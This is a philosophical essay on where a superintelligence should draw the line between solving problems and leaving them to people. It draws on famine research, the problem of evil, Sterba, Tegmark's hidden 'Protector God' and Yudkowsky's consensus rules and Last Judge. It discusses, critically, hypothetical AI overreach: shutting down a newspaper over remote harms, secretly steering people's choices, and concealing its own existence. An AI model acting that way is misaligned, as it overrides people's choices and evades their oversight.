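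Plümper and Neumayer studied 130 poorer countries from 1972 to 2000 and found that famine deaths were possible in democracies but likely to be lower than in autocracies. Their explanation is that feeding the hungry raises taxes or food prices for everyone else, so a government that wants votes may neglect a famine that affects only a small group. The more people a famine threatens, the more likely the government is to act.

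The Indian state of Bihar is one example. Official records suggest between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths there in 1966 and 1967, though the records are unreliable. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. The state government lost the election, and its successor declared a famine.

*Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) compares famines with scores for freedom of expression and finds that most big famines happened where people had little of it. Two exceptions were Malawi, where the government could do very little because it had almost no control over its economic policy, and southern Sudan in 1988, where the famine struck a minority with little political power. Rubin's *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (2008) also stresses that Malawi already had pluralistic institutions.

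Elections and a free press probably make large famines less likely, but they don't rule out small ones. Some of the apparent effect may also come from peace and wealth, which make it easier both to hold elections and to feed people. Preventing famine would therefore be a poor reason for a superintelligence to impose democracy on a country, especially since it could deliver the food itself.

### A model of linked problems

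A simple model illustrates how quickly the list of problems could grow, though nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose there are a large number of problems, and each has on average *c* others among its causes, linked at random. Suppose also that to end a harm, a superintelligence must remove all its causes, then all of their causes, and so on.

If *c* is 0.5, a harm has on average half a cause directly behind it, a quarter of a cause one step further back, and an eighth beyond that. These add up to one. In general, as long as *c* is below 1,

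*c* + *c*² + *c*³ + … = *c*/(1 − *c*)

At *c* = 0.9, the total is nine. Above 1, every step back adds more problems than the last, and the list keeps growing until the chains run into problems that are already on it. By then the list contains a share *s* of all problems, where

*s* = 1 − e^(−*cs*)

and e is about 2.718. To see why, pick any problem. It stays off the list only if no problem on the list has it as a cause. The list holds a share *s* of all problems and each has *c* causes, so a problem turns up as a cause *cs* times on average. When links fall at random, the chance that it never turns up is e^(−*cs*). That must equal the share of problems left off the list, which is 1 − *s*.

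The formula has *s* on both sides, but we can check an answer by substituting it. If *c* is 1.5 and the list holds 58% of all problems, each problem turns up 1.5 × 0.58 = 0.87 times on average. The chance that a problem never turns up is e^(−0.87), or 42%, which leaves 58% on the list.

| Average number of causes (*c*) | Problems behind one harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | Up to 18% of all problems |
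| 1.5 | Up to 58% of all problems |
| 2 | Up to 80% of all problems |

The table gives "up to" figures because some chains end early. At *c* = 1.5, about 58% of harms draw in the large share, and the other 42% have fewer than two causes behind them on average. The sharp change comes at *c* = 1. A superintelligence that estimated *c* at 0.9 when it was really 1.1 would expect to solve nine extra problems but might end up solving nearly a fifth of all problems.

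But real causes cluster in a few places. Afghanistan, Sudan, Yemen and seven other countries contain two-thirds of the people facing acute hunger, according to UN Geneva, and war also contributes to many of their other problems. This clustering makes the average a poor guide to how far chains spread. Chains can spread widely even with an average below 1 if a problem that contributes to many others, such as war, has many causes of its own, and they can die out even with an average above 1 if it has few.

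Real causes also form loops. War ruins harvests, and hungry men join armies because armies feed them. Once a chain of causes returns to war, following it further adds no new problems to the list.

A superintelligence doesn't have to remove every cause of a problem to solve it. The World Peace Foundation's *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous* describes the causes of famines as multiple, complicated and often idiosyncratic, and reports that famines became more common even as the share of the world's people who are hungry fell from 8.7% in 2022 to 8.2% in 2024. Many famines happen only when several things go wrong at once, such as a failed harvest, families without savings and a government that doesn't help. Fixing one of these can be enough to keep people alive. A superintelligence could then choose the remedy that interfered least with people's own decisions and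 ignore the other causes.

### Leaving the quarrel and stopping the bullet

A superintelligence can often interfere least by acting only at the last step. If two families hated each other over a field, for example, it could leave the feud alone and only keep the gun from firing when one of the sons pulled the trigger.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a similar arrangement in *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993). Many Christians say that God allows people to do evil because their freedom is so valuable. Lewis asks whether people could have that freedom without any victims. An all-powerful God could put everyone in what he calls a "playpen", where people choose freely but their evil choices do no harm. Stalin could have given the same orders with the same cruelty, unaware that anything was different, and nobody would have suffered.

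Lewis then raises the obvious objection that Stalin's freedom would have mattered much less. He says that freely choosing a breakfast cereal is worthless because nothing depends on it. Stalin's choices were significant partly because he was choosing between good and evil, and partly because the well-being of millions depended on them. If freedom has to be significant to justify the evil in the world, God can't make everybody safe.

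Lewis imagines God answering a prayer from a prisoner in a Soviet labour camp. God refuses to free him, explaining that if God had been ready to step in whenever Stalin showed no mercy, the prisoner's fate would never really have been in Stalin's hands. Lewis, an atheist who says he would like the Christian explanation to have some success, is undecided about whether this answer is monstrous.

Anyone who wants a superintelligence to let murders happen so that people's choices stay significant has to give the prisoner the same answer. Lewis asks why human beings shouldn't also abandon victims for the sake of their attackers' freedom. One reply is that rescuers have important choices of their own to make. Another, from the philosopher John Bishop, is that human protection often fails, so it only partly restricts attackers and what they do still matters.

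Bishop's reply gives little support to a superintelligence whose protection almost never failed, but a puzzle that Lewis raises at the end of this part of his paper does support one. When people decide whether to stop an attacker, they give no weight at all to the significance of his freedom, rather than merely judging that the victim's life outweighs it. Lewis can't say why. A woman who sees a man aim at a child and knocks his arm aside doesn't regret having made his choice less momentous, and it is hard to see why she should start to regret it if she never failed to stop such attacks.

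The objection is stronger when it concerns good people. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd saves lives. If guns couldn't hurt anyone, his refusal would save nobody, and he would lose the chance to do something heroic. That is a real loss, but he can have that chance only if the crowd is in danger. Anyone in the crowd who is killed loses the chance to make their own choices, such as whom to marry and what to work for.

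Choices can also matter when nobody gets hurt. Lewis describes a splendid painting that has slowly become covered in dirt and is now splendid in a different way. Whether or not someone cleans it, something irreplaceable is lost, but neither choice is wicked. A superintelligence that stopped every bullet would leave choices like this intact, and so would one that stopped killings but let people lose their friends, elections and savings.

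### How stopping the bullet changes the quarrel

In Lewis's example, Stalin doesn't know he is in a playpen, where his choices can't harm anyone. To keep a real dictator from finding out, a superintelligence would have to forge reports of millions of deaths. It would do better to tell everyone that guns no longer work on people, even though this would change how people behaved.

If a superintelligence made it impossible for soldiers to hurt anyone, a ruler who held a province by force would soon lose it, because threats work only if people believe them. That would decide a political question the superintelligence meant to leave open. It might also help an occupier. If an army had occupied a village the day before, its soldiers could stay in the villagers' houses and nobody could drive them out. The superintelligence would then have to decide whether a family may push a soldier out of its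 home.

Stopping violence generally helps those who rely on persuasion or numbers and harms those who rely on weapons. Most people would welcome that, but a superintelligence that says it is leaving a quarrel alone should admit that it has changed who is likely to win.

Acting at the last step also means having to act repeatedly. Food aid is the closest comparison in ordinary politics, since it feeds people without changing what made them hungry. In Bihar, foreign donors sent most of the roughly 2.5 million tons of grain that reached the hungry districts, and Plümper and Neumayer think this limited the deaths. In North Korea in the 1990s, officials and soldiers took much of the aid, and the government cut off whole regions it didn't need for its survival. Several relief organisations left.

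A superintelligence could avoid North Korea's problem by delivering food to each household. Hunger after the aid stops would be harder to prevent. Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls* describes a study of countries that suddenly lost much of their food aid. Hunger then rose in autocracies, while democracies kept their people fed. People whose governments don't answer to them would need a superintelligence's help for as long as those governments lasted.

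That may still be better than replacing the government, but it isn't a reason to act at the last step every time. The last step in malaria is treating a sick child, and nobody would want a superintelligence to wait until then. It could vaccinate the child years earlier, because the parasite has no claim to be left alone and nobody has chosen it. Drought and crop disease are similar. When the earlier cause is people's decisions or beliefs, there is much more reason to wait for the last step. A superintelligence should end the blight that ruins the wheat, but leave a bad farm policy to voters and make sure no one starves because of it.

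A restrained superintelligence can't always wait until the last step to intervene. Acting after a virus has been released is too late, so preventing a catastrophe may require watching laboratories.

### The cost of leaving research to people

Some people would go further and leave medical research to human scientists as well. WHO estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, slightly more than in 2023. If human researchers took five years longer than a superintelligence to end the disease, and deaths stayed at that level, the delay would cost

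5 × 610,000 = 3.05 million lives.

Deaths might fall below that level, because people are already doing a great deal to prevent them. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that the wider use of new nets, vaccines and other tools helped prevent a million deaths in 2024. If health workers cut annual deaths by a fifth of the 2024 figure each year, the delay would lead to 610,000 deaths in the first year and 122,000 in the fifth, for a total of 1.83 million over the five years. But five years is an optimistic guess, given that scientists have been trying to defeat the parasite since they identified it in 1880.

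Far more people would die from the delay than would gain from it. If 10,000 researchers all valued their part in the search, about 305 people would die of malaria over five years for each of them, mostly young children who had no part in it. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, about 310 million people would die in those five years, though a superintelligence could not prevent every death.

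Delaying the solution to one problem also delays any solution that depends on it. If a malaria vaccine depends on an open question about how the immune system remembers an infection, leaving that question to immunologists lets just as many people die as leaving the vaccine to them.

A superintelligence could sometimes provide a solution without explaining it. It could supply a vaccine straight away and let immunologists work out why it succeeds. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. But people might come to depend on a medicine they couldn't improve or replace, so they should be able to get the explanation whenever they ask.

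### What happens to the problems that are left

The harm done by delay is a reason for a superintelligence to solve more problems. But solving the grave ones also makes smaller ones matter less, because much of a small problem's importance comes from a bigger one that depends on it. A clerk who checks the temperature of a vaccine store does dull work that matters a great deal, but that work would no longer matter if nobody could fall ill.

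In the model, which is only a rough guide, an average harm has nine problems behind it when *c* = 0.9. A superintelligence that removed all the harm's causes would leave people none of those nine to solve. If it stopped only the last step, people would still have all nine, but solving them would no longer help prevent that harm, which was one reason to solve them.

Less would depend on politics too. Sen values democracy partly because it forces governments to listen to people in need, and this would matter less if nobody could starve. But he also thinks that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and that citizens learn from one another and work out their priorities by arguing in public. In Kerala, in southern India, for example, the average number of children per woman fell to 1.7, lower than in China, without coercion. Sen credits much of the change to public discussion of how large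 families affect young women. A superintelligence could have handed out contraceptives, but it couldn't have held that discussion on behalf of the people of Kerala.

Sen also warns that people may not notice they need democracy until something goes wrong. Indonesians may not have missed it much while their economy was growing, but in the crisis of the late 1990s the newly poor had nobody who would listen to them. If a superintelligence prevented every disaster, citizens might stop reading newspapers and voting because nothing terrible happened when they didn't. They would then have no way to protect themselves if the superintelligence failed.

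Each problem that a superintelligence solves leaves people with one fewer way to be useful to each other, and this loss may grow as fewer useful things are left to do. Games are a poor replacement because nobody needs the players to win. This loss is not a good reason to let anyone die of malaria, but it counts for more as the remaining problems become less serious. Ending malaria would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, whereas ending hay fever would save hardly any and ending bad cooking would save none.

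A reader commenting under *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* proposes a "soft cap", under which an AI would make life much better but leave people room to improve their own lives and one another's. Such a cap would fit a superintelligence that began with the worst problems and stopped before the mild ones. The proposal doesn't specify where to stop, so people would have to look for that point by watching what happens.

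### Signs that the line has moved too far

One sign that a superintelligence was solving too much would be that people's efforts stopped making a difference. Suppose one town runs its school carefully and another neglects its own, but the children in both turn out equally well educated because the superintelligence makes up the shortfall. Yudkowsky's gap-filling AI did the same to the person trying to earn a million dollars. A guarantee that every child learns to read would be different, because the careful town could still give its children a better education than the guarantee provides.

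A superintelligence may also go too far by citing remote harms to justify what it does. Suppose it shuts down a newspaper because the articles may anger voters, who may elect a reckless president, who may start a war, which may cause a famine. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that the newspaper leads to a famine this way is about 6% (0.5⁴). The superintelligence could instead feed people if the famine came. This kind of reasoning could make nearly anything count as a cause of some disaster. A superintelligence takes too much from people when it removes a distant cause that they have chosen, although it could have stopped the harm directly.

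The change would be harder to see if it worked by managing people's lives in detail. Lewis discusses a God who lets people choose freely only when He foresees that they won't do wrong. Lewis considers the objection that such a God would deceive people about when they are free, but finds it weak because God could tell them about the policy. He takes more seriously Bishop's worry that God would have to manage everyone's life so closely that there could be no fully autonomous loving relationship between Him and them.

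A superintelligence that predicted people well could delay a man's train whenever he was in a bad temper and about to meet his brother. He would never hit his brother, but he wouldn't know that the delays had prevented it. If the superintelligence caught his arm instead, he would know what he had tried to do and could decide what to do about it. People could ask a superintelligence how often it had changed their circumstances to change their choices, and a large number would be a bad sign even if every change had been kind.

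Lewis also describes a man who would do evil on the first day he was left free, whichever day that was, so restraining him would only postpone the evil. Something like this may be true of ordinary people who have never had to control themselves. If quarrels became more vicious each time a superintelligence relaxed its protection, that protection would have been preventing people from learning to live together.

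A superintelligence could check whether solving one problem had taken others out of people's control, or created the kind of dependence that food aid can, by letting people try to manage without it. A country could run its own vaccination clinics for a year while the superintelligence stood ready to step in before anyone died. If the clinics worked badly but improved, people would still be able to work on the problem themselves. If nobody knew how to run a clinic or thought it worth learning, the superintelligence would have controlled the disease but left people without the skill or the will to do so themselves.

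## Whether the line can be principled, and who should draw it

A superintelligence might learn from experience roughly when it was solving too much, but it needs an exact line to decide about particular people. If it removed any pain that would reach 7 on the 0 to 10 scale and left milder pain alone, a man whose pain reached 6.99 would have to bear it while his neighbour, whose pain would have reached 7, felt nothing. He could ask why, since neither of them could tell the two pains apart.

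If the superintelligence agrees that a difference of 0.01 never matters, it has to relieve him too, and then the woman at 6.98, and after 700 such steps no pain is left to relieve. But it may leave an itch alone, so by the same assumption it may leave something 0.01 worse, and eventually a cluster headache. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap.

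*Vagueness and the Problem of Evil* (Oliveira 2021) explains the paradox with baldness. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, yet some men clearly are bald and others clearly aren't. Likewise, agony is clearly different from an itch, but the paradox casts doubt on whether a superintelligence could have a good reason to draw the line at 7 rather than 6.99. Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar problem for decades, because people who believe in a good and all-powerful God have to explain why he prevents some evils and allows others.

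### Why there may be no least amount of evil

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, answers with a story that he claims only that nobody can rule out if there is a God. In the story, the first humans misused their free will and cut themselves off from God. God wants them to return by choice, which they won't do unless they understand how terrible life without him is. He prevents many horrors, such as landslides that would crush buses full of schoolchildren, but has to allow a great many others so that people understand this.

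No particular horror is necessary, though. If God had prevented one more, people would have understood their situation just as well. Van Inwagen concludes that there is no minimum number of horrors that would serve God's purpose, just as there is no minimum number of raindrops that could have kept England fertile in the nineteenth century. God has to stop preventing horrors somewhere, and wherever he stops, he could have saved more victims without losing anything.

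This conflicts with a principle that many people find obvious, that nobody should allow an evil they could prevent unless allowing it brings about a greater good or avoids something at least as bad. Van Inwagen tests the principle on Blodgett, who has been sentenced to ten years for assault. If the only point of prison is to deter crime, Blodgett can ask to leave a day early, since nine years and 364 days would deter crime just as well. An official who accepts the principle has to grant this request, and then the next one for the same reason. If Blodgett starts early enough, about 3,650 requests will keep him out of prison entirely.

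Van Inwagen thinks this refutes the principle. "You have to draw a line somewhere", he writes, and its exact place may be arbitrary. Welfare states draw such a line whenever they set a budget, because another $1,000 would always save some family from misery without damaging the economy.

A restrained superintelligence would get requests like Blodgett's. Suppose it leaves a million mild problems so that people have things to work on. Hay fever sufferers could point out that curing them would leave 999,999, which is plenty. Everyone else with a mild problem could say the same, and if the superintelligence granted every request, it would solve them all. If van Inwagen is right, it is allowed to refuse some of these people even if it has no reason to refuse them rather than others.

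### Good reasons for a rough line

If God could always manage with one evil fewer, it seems that he could manage with none, which contradicts van Inwagen's story that God needs some evil. *Peter van Inwagen on Gratuitous Evil* (Kraay, 2014) discusses this difficulty and a solution from Michael Schrynemakers, who proposes claiming only that there is no sharp boundary between amounts of suffering that are definitely enough for God's purposes and amounts that definitely aren't.

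Even when a boundary is vague, you can choose a point well to one side of it. Kraay imagines that God needs a hairy prophet. Nobody can say how many hairs make a man hairy, but God would have no reason to pick a borderline case. A superintelligence that aims to end agony can likewise set its line well below the mildest pain that anyone could reasonably call agony. Choosing 5.2 over 5.3 would still be arbitrary, but the superintelligence would have a very good reason not to choose 9.

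Kraay's own objection is that van Inwagen assumes God could sensibly "satisfice", that is, accept a good enough option while knowing of a better one. Kraay thinks van Inwagen gives too little reason to believe this of a perfect being.

A superintelligence can answer this objection more easily if some amount of help is best, so that lives get better as it solves more problems and then worse once it has taken too many away. A small error in placing the line near that best amount would do almost no harm. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best line, a line 50 times as far off loses 2,500 times as much. This suggests that a superintelligence should take great care to get the line roughly right but need not worry much about its exact position. However, a small loss overall may still be a large one for a person just below the line.

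Oliveira thinks van Inwagen overlooks some of the official's reasons. Releasing Blodgett early would be unfair to prisoners who served their full sentences for similar crimes. Prison also deters people partly because they know that officials won't shorten a sentence just because somebody asks. So the official can have good reasons to refuse an early release, even though nobody knows how many days in prison are needed to deter crime.

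Both reasons apply to a superintelligence. It would be unfair to cure hay fever because its sufferers complained loudest while leaving equally mild problems alone. People would also hesitate to spend years on a problem if the superintelligence might solve it after the next complaint. These are reasons to keep to a line once it exists, but they don't show where to draw it. A nine-year sentence would be as fair as a ten-year one if every court imposed it.

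### Sterba's firm line

The philosopher James Sterba argues in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* that a good God would have drawn a very different line. He compares God with a just state, and says an all-powerful God would do at least what such a state tries to do.

Sterba's main requirement is to prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of wrongdoing whenever that is easy and violates nobody's rights. Two further requirements rule out common excuses for permitting such harm. Nobody should permit it in order to give other people benefits that they would morally prefer not to get in that way. Nor should anyone permit it in order to give the victims benefits they have no right to, if those benefits could be provided harmlessly. Sterba applies similar requirements to natural evils such as disease. A scientist who wanted to cure malaria herself would presumably not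 want the chance if children had to die for it, so the superintelligence couldn't use her ambition as a reason to wait.

Sterba's publisher quotes William Hasker, a philosopher who believes in God, as saying that the requirements look fairly weak and therefore plausible. But they would demand much more of a superintelligence than of a person. A passer-by who can't swim is excused from rescuing someone in a rough sea because the rescue isn't "easy", but a superintelligence would find almost every rescue easy.

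One objection is that a line like this would keep moving. After the superintelligence had ended the worst evils, the worst of those left might seem horrendous compared with the rest, until it had ended them all and people no longer made any choices that mattered. Sterba replies that God would intervene only against serious harm and would leave people free to commit lesser wrongs. If a bystander tried to stop an attack, God would make sure that she succeeded. If she did nothing, he would prevent the worst of the harm but leave the victim with a smaller injury that the bystander could have prevented. *Michael Tooley's Comments on James Sterba's Book* counts this "constrained intervention" among the book's attractive ideas.

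A superintelligence could copy this arrangement, and unlike games, it would preserve situations in which other people really need the bystander's help. But a child would have a bruised arm so that a stranger could have a choice that mattered, and the child would have a fair complaint. So the remaining injuries would have to be very small.

Another objection is that the world would become unpredictable if bullets sometimes vanished in flight. Kraay reports that van Inwagen uses a similar idea to explain why animals suffer. Van Inwagen thinks it might be at least as bad for a world to be "massively irregular" as to contain as much animal suffering as ours does. A superintelligence could avoid this irregularity by making its protection consistent. If guns never worked on people, everyone could learn this and rely on it.

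"Significant" and "horrendous" are vague, so Sterba's line isn't sharp either, but murder and torture are clear cases. Van Inwagen's argument about raindrops also assumes that God's plan requires a large number of horrors. A superintelligence has no plan that requires any, since people have plenty of other problems to work on. The minimum number it should aim for is therefore zero. Van Inwagen's argument is a stronger objection to drawing a line among milder problems, where a superintelligence wants to leave many for people to solve and no particular one is essential.

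### What a maker has to answer for

Van Inwagen doesn't think people may always act as God does in his story. He describes Dorothy, who has angina and needs to stop smoking and lose weight. Her doctor has a drug that would end the pain without curing her, but knows she won't change her habits without the pain. Van Inwagen suspects the doctor should prescribe the drug if Dorothy insists, because he is her fellow adult and has no business "playing God". Van Inwagen thinks this objection doesn't obviously apply to God.

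It does apply to a superintelligence, because people built it. If the machine left Dorothy in pain for her own good, she could ask its makers why they had designed it to do that. Some believers say God may have reasons no human could understand. The makers can't say this about their own design, and they could say it about the machine's decisions only if people already had good grounds to trust the machine.

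The makers also can't promise the compensation that God offers in van Inwagen's story, where all undeserved suffering eventually ends and an eternity of love outweighs it. He admits that even if the story were true, it would be little comfort to the victims of horrors God didn't prevent. He compares himself to a board of inquiry into a child's death in surgery, whose job is to find out whether anyone was at fault, not to comfort the parents. A superintelligence's makers could face a real board, which could order them to move the line.

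The makers have a better excuse than God in one respect, because they didn't create malaria or cancer, and people usually blame someone more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. But if their superintelligence could end malaria and doesn't, they are less like passers-by at a swimming pool than like managers who hired the lifeguard and told him when not to attempt a rescue.

### A protector that hides

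Nobody could question the makers of Tegmark's "Protector God", because nobody would be sure that this superintelligence existed. Conn describes it as nearly all-knowing and all-powerful. It aims to make people as happy as possible but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark notes that a superintelligence that hides its existence would have to allow some preventable suffering to stay hidden. He compares it with the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know where German submarines will attack but prevent only some of the attacks, so that Germany won't guess that they have broken its code.

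A hidden protector would have to draw its line based more on what people might notice than on how severe the harm was. It could cure a child's leukaemia, because the disease sometimes responds unexpectedly well to treatment, but it could never regrow a soldier's leg. Doctors would also credit useless drugs with cures the protector had secretly performed, and might stop looking for better drugs.

The best argument for the Protector God is that people would feel in control and be happier, but someone who found out that a machine had arranged her successes would probably feel cheated. The protector's secrecy also prevents people from objecting to the line. Someone who loses a leg in a world with a known protector can demand to know why it didn't help and campaign for a different rule.

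### Five rival answers

A superintelligence could draw its line by kind of problem, leaving art, mathematics and politics to people and taking over medicine and defence. The best argument for this is that anyone could understand the line and check whether the superintelligence was keeping to it. It would also protect whole activities, including the serious parts that make the rest worth doing. But each kind contains problems that hardly anyone would want to keep, such as famine and severe depression.

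In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a book due in 2026, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as an analogy for a superintelligence serving humans. In one version, the ant hill is a "sacred concept" that the humans may never alter, though they may do almost anything else to protect the ants. They fill Mars with laboratories and work on preventing volcanic eruptions. But they can't take any ants to another planet, even though the ants might have liked to go, because the hills there would have to be slightly different. Similarly, a list of the kinds of problem that a superintelligence must never touch could also rule out things that people would have wanted but couldn't yet imagine.

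A line by severity depends on what people stand to lose, so it treats a grave illness and a grave injustice alike. Its weakness is the man whose pain is 6.99, just below the line, but the problem comes partly from removing all of one person's pain and none of another's, which a cap on pain doesn't do.

| Pain without help | All pain of 7 or more removed | Pain capped at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
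| 6.99 | 6.99 | 6.99 |
| 7.01 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 7 |

Under the rule that removes pain, the man at 6.99 would be better off if he hurt himself a little more. Under the cap, he has no reason to, and people who start with nearly equal pain end up with nearly equal pain. But the cap leaves a person at 9 in much more pain than the removal rule does, so it should be lower than 7. Unlike death, most problems can be relieved by degrees, so a superintelligence can offer a little more help as a problem gets a little worse.

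Letting each person choose respects that a problem can be a burden to one person and a project to another. This works well for pain and ageing, where one person's choice need not determine anyone else's, but badly for wars and open theorems, because nobody can have a war ended or a proof published for themselves alone.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI that gives each individual their own wish might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start. If the AI begins by following what humanity agrees on, people can later decide that everyone should choose separately. But if it begins with separate choices, nobody can change the arrangement for everyone, so the programmers would have to define "individual" correctly for all time. He worries that because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, an AI that developed only the baby's own wishes might produce a strange "super-infant" instead of a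 grown person. He admits that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with that.

A compromise would be to let people choose for themselves wherever they could recover from a mistake, with expert advice if they asked for it. Somebody would still have to decide which mistakes are recoverable and what happens to people who can't choose.

A fixed line would help people plan, even if a superintelligence could judge each case better without one. People make rules because judges are busy, ignorant and sometimes corrupt. A superintelligence could consider every case on its merits, so a rule would only make it do worse in some of them. That is a good argument against a line if all that matters is getting each case right. But without a line, a researcher who couldn't predict which problems would still be open next year might not start on any, and nobody could tell a wise exception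 from an unfair one. The simple background rules that Yudkowsky favours would let people plan.

Limiting a superintelligence to actions that people can understand may also prevent it from helping them. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use a fungicide, and many colonies die. A rule about results avoids this problem, because people don't need to understand a vaccine to understand a promise that no one will die of malaria.

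The remaining answer is to admit that the line is arbitrary and publish it, like a speed limit. Nobody can show that 50 kilometres an hour is right and 51 is wrong, but once there is a limit, drivers know what to do, the police can treat them alike, and residents can campaign for a lower one. These are close to Oliveira's reasons for refusing Blodgett. A published line also keeps the superintelligence from inventing a new excuse for every intervention.

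A speed limit can be arbitrary only within a reasonable range, though. No town could justify a limit of 200 outside a school by saying it had to draw a line somewhere. A driver who thinks the limit is too low also loses only a few minutes, whereas someone just on the wrong side of a superintelligence's line might have to live with a bad back. An arbitrary line is therefore much easier to defend between two mild problems than near agony or death.

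### How much agreement is enough?

If no argument can settle exactly where the line goes, people have to decide. Yudkowsky wants an AI that follows humanity's shared wishes to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also wants the required agreement to grow with the number of possible futures an action would close off. A modest consensus is enough to rule out one terrible future, because all the others stay open, but steering everyone into one particular future requires a very strong consensus, because it closes off nearly all the others.

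His AI should also be cautious when it can't tell what people would want. Where humanity hasn't yet made up its mind, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too confused to predict, an early version should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely.

One objection is that any bar for agreement could do great harm. If the bar is very high, a small group who believe death is good for people could block an end to ageing for everyone else. If the bar is low, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%. The difference between preventing and steering helps a little, because killing the 1% would be steering rather than preventing, and the victims would oppose it as strongly as possible.

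A superintelligence should need much less agreement to offer a treatment for ageing than to make everyone immortal, because offering a treatment would close off very few futures, while making everyone immortal would close off every future in which people grow old. Most Americans in the 2013 Pew survey didn't want such a treatment for themselves, but that is no reason to withhold it from those who did.

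A rule that makes it easy to prevent things could also make it easy to ban a minority's religion. The ban would close off only a narrow range of futures, so under Yudkowsky's rule it might need less consensus than building the minority a temple. The rule therefore protects unpopular groups less from being forbidden things than from being steered. Requiring much more agreement before a superintelligence forbids what people do among themselves could fix this, but it would amount to giving them a right, which Yudkowsky refuses to write in.

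Whatever the bar is, somebody has to choose it before the AI can work out what people agree on, so the choice can't come from that agreement. Yudkowsky moved his rules on agreement out of the starting design because of a similar problem. If the starting rules required compromise, people could remove that requirement only by compromising about it.

Some people would make agreement easier by having the superintelligence follow the wishes of only a small, like-minded group, such as its programmers. But if the programmers, on reflection, would respect everyone else's wishes, it is hard to see what they would lose by including everyone. If they wouldn't, everyone else has good reason to object.

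### Why Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights

Christian Rovner, who sent Yudkowsky questions about his proposal, was uneasy that a majority could decide what happened to everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that if only 20% of people cared about fairness, the other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He still refused to add a list of inalienable rights to the proposal. He argued that an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believed in them, so writing down his own would impose his morality on everybody. He also thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

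He supports this by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to build in their own moral principles. He would tell them to include all of humanity and to allow for being wrong, and he thinks he should follow the same advice.

If each right on a list of ten had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 3% (0.7¹⁰). For a list of four, such as protection from agony, involuntary death, catastrophe and coercion, the chance would be 24%. But those four are more likely to be correct than a typical entry on one man's list, because people who disagree about nearly everything else want these protections.

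Yudkowsky mainly fears a mistake that nobody can correct later. That is a strong argument against permanent rights, but a weaker one against provisional rights that people could repeal. People could narrow a provisional ban on killing if it proved too broad, but they couldn't bring back those who died for lack of a ban. Yudkowsky expected humanity to adopt a bill of rights eventually. Until then, a minority would depend on the majority's better nature and on the AI's prediction of it.

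### Who checks the result

Yudkowsky does allow one possible safeguard, a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the future the AI was about to create and answer yes or no. The judge could stop the AI but not adjust it, because adjusting it would amount to taking over the world. If the answer was no, the programmers could try a different design, but Yudkowsky would limit them to about three tries. Choosing among three designs gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), whereas trying sixteen would mean looking for one that suited them.

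Yudkowsky also sees how a good judge could make a terrible mistake. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but horrified by marriages between black and white people, as even most abolitionists would have been. Yudkowsky is sure that something about a good future would horrify people today. A judge who looked at a sample of predicted lives might find it easier to recognise cruelty, but couldn't reliably tell moral progress from moral collapse.

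Conitzer imagines humans setting up a committee for the same task, the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. It decides that a few ants would like to travel at almost the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case. People may one day face choices as far beyond them as this one is beyond ants, and a superintelligence might then have to guess what they would want. But the problems considered here are much more familiar. People know what it is to be in pain, to lose a parent or to want to finish a proof themselves, so they can say where they want the line without anyone extrapolating their wishes very far.

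*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take an online survey accompanying *Life 3.0*. The survey asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and which of Tegmark's 12 futures they preferred, including the Protector God, the Gatekeeper and a "Benevolent Dictator" that openly runs society. Respondents chose to take part, many probably because they already cared about AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what humanity wants. Their choices between whole futures also reveal little about how they would want particular problems handled, since someone might like the Protector God's help but hate its secrecy.

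The Future of Life Institute, which ran that survey, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, with oversight like that of medicines rather than industry self-regulation. The question was about today's companies, but it bears on who should draw a superintelligence's line, because its makers will choose the first version. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers can't avoid making this choice, since even handing the decision to humanity is a decision. To avoid having more say than everyone else, they could publish their first line, let the people it leaves in pain appeal against it, and give somebody outside the company the power to move it.
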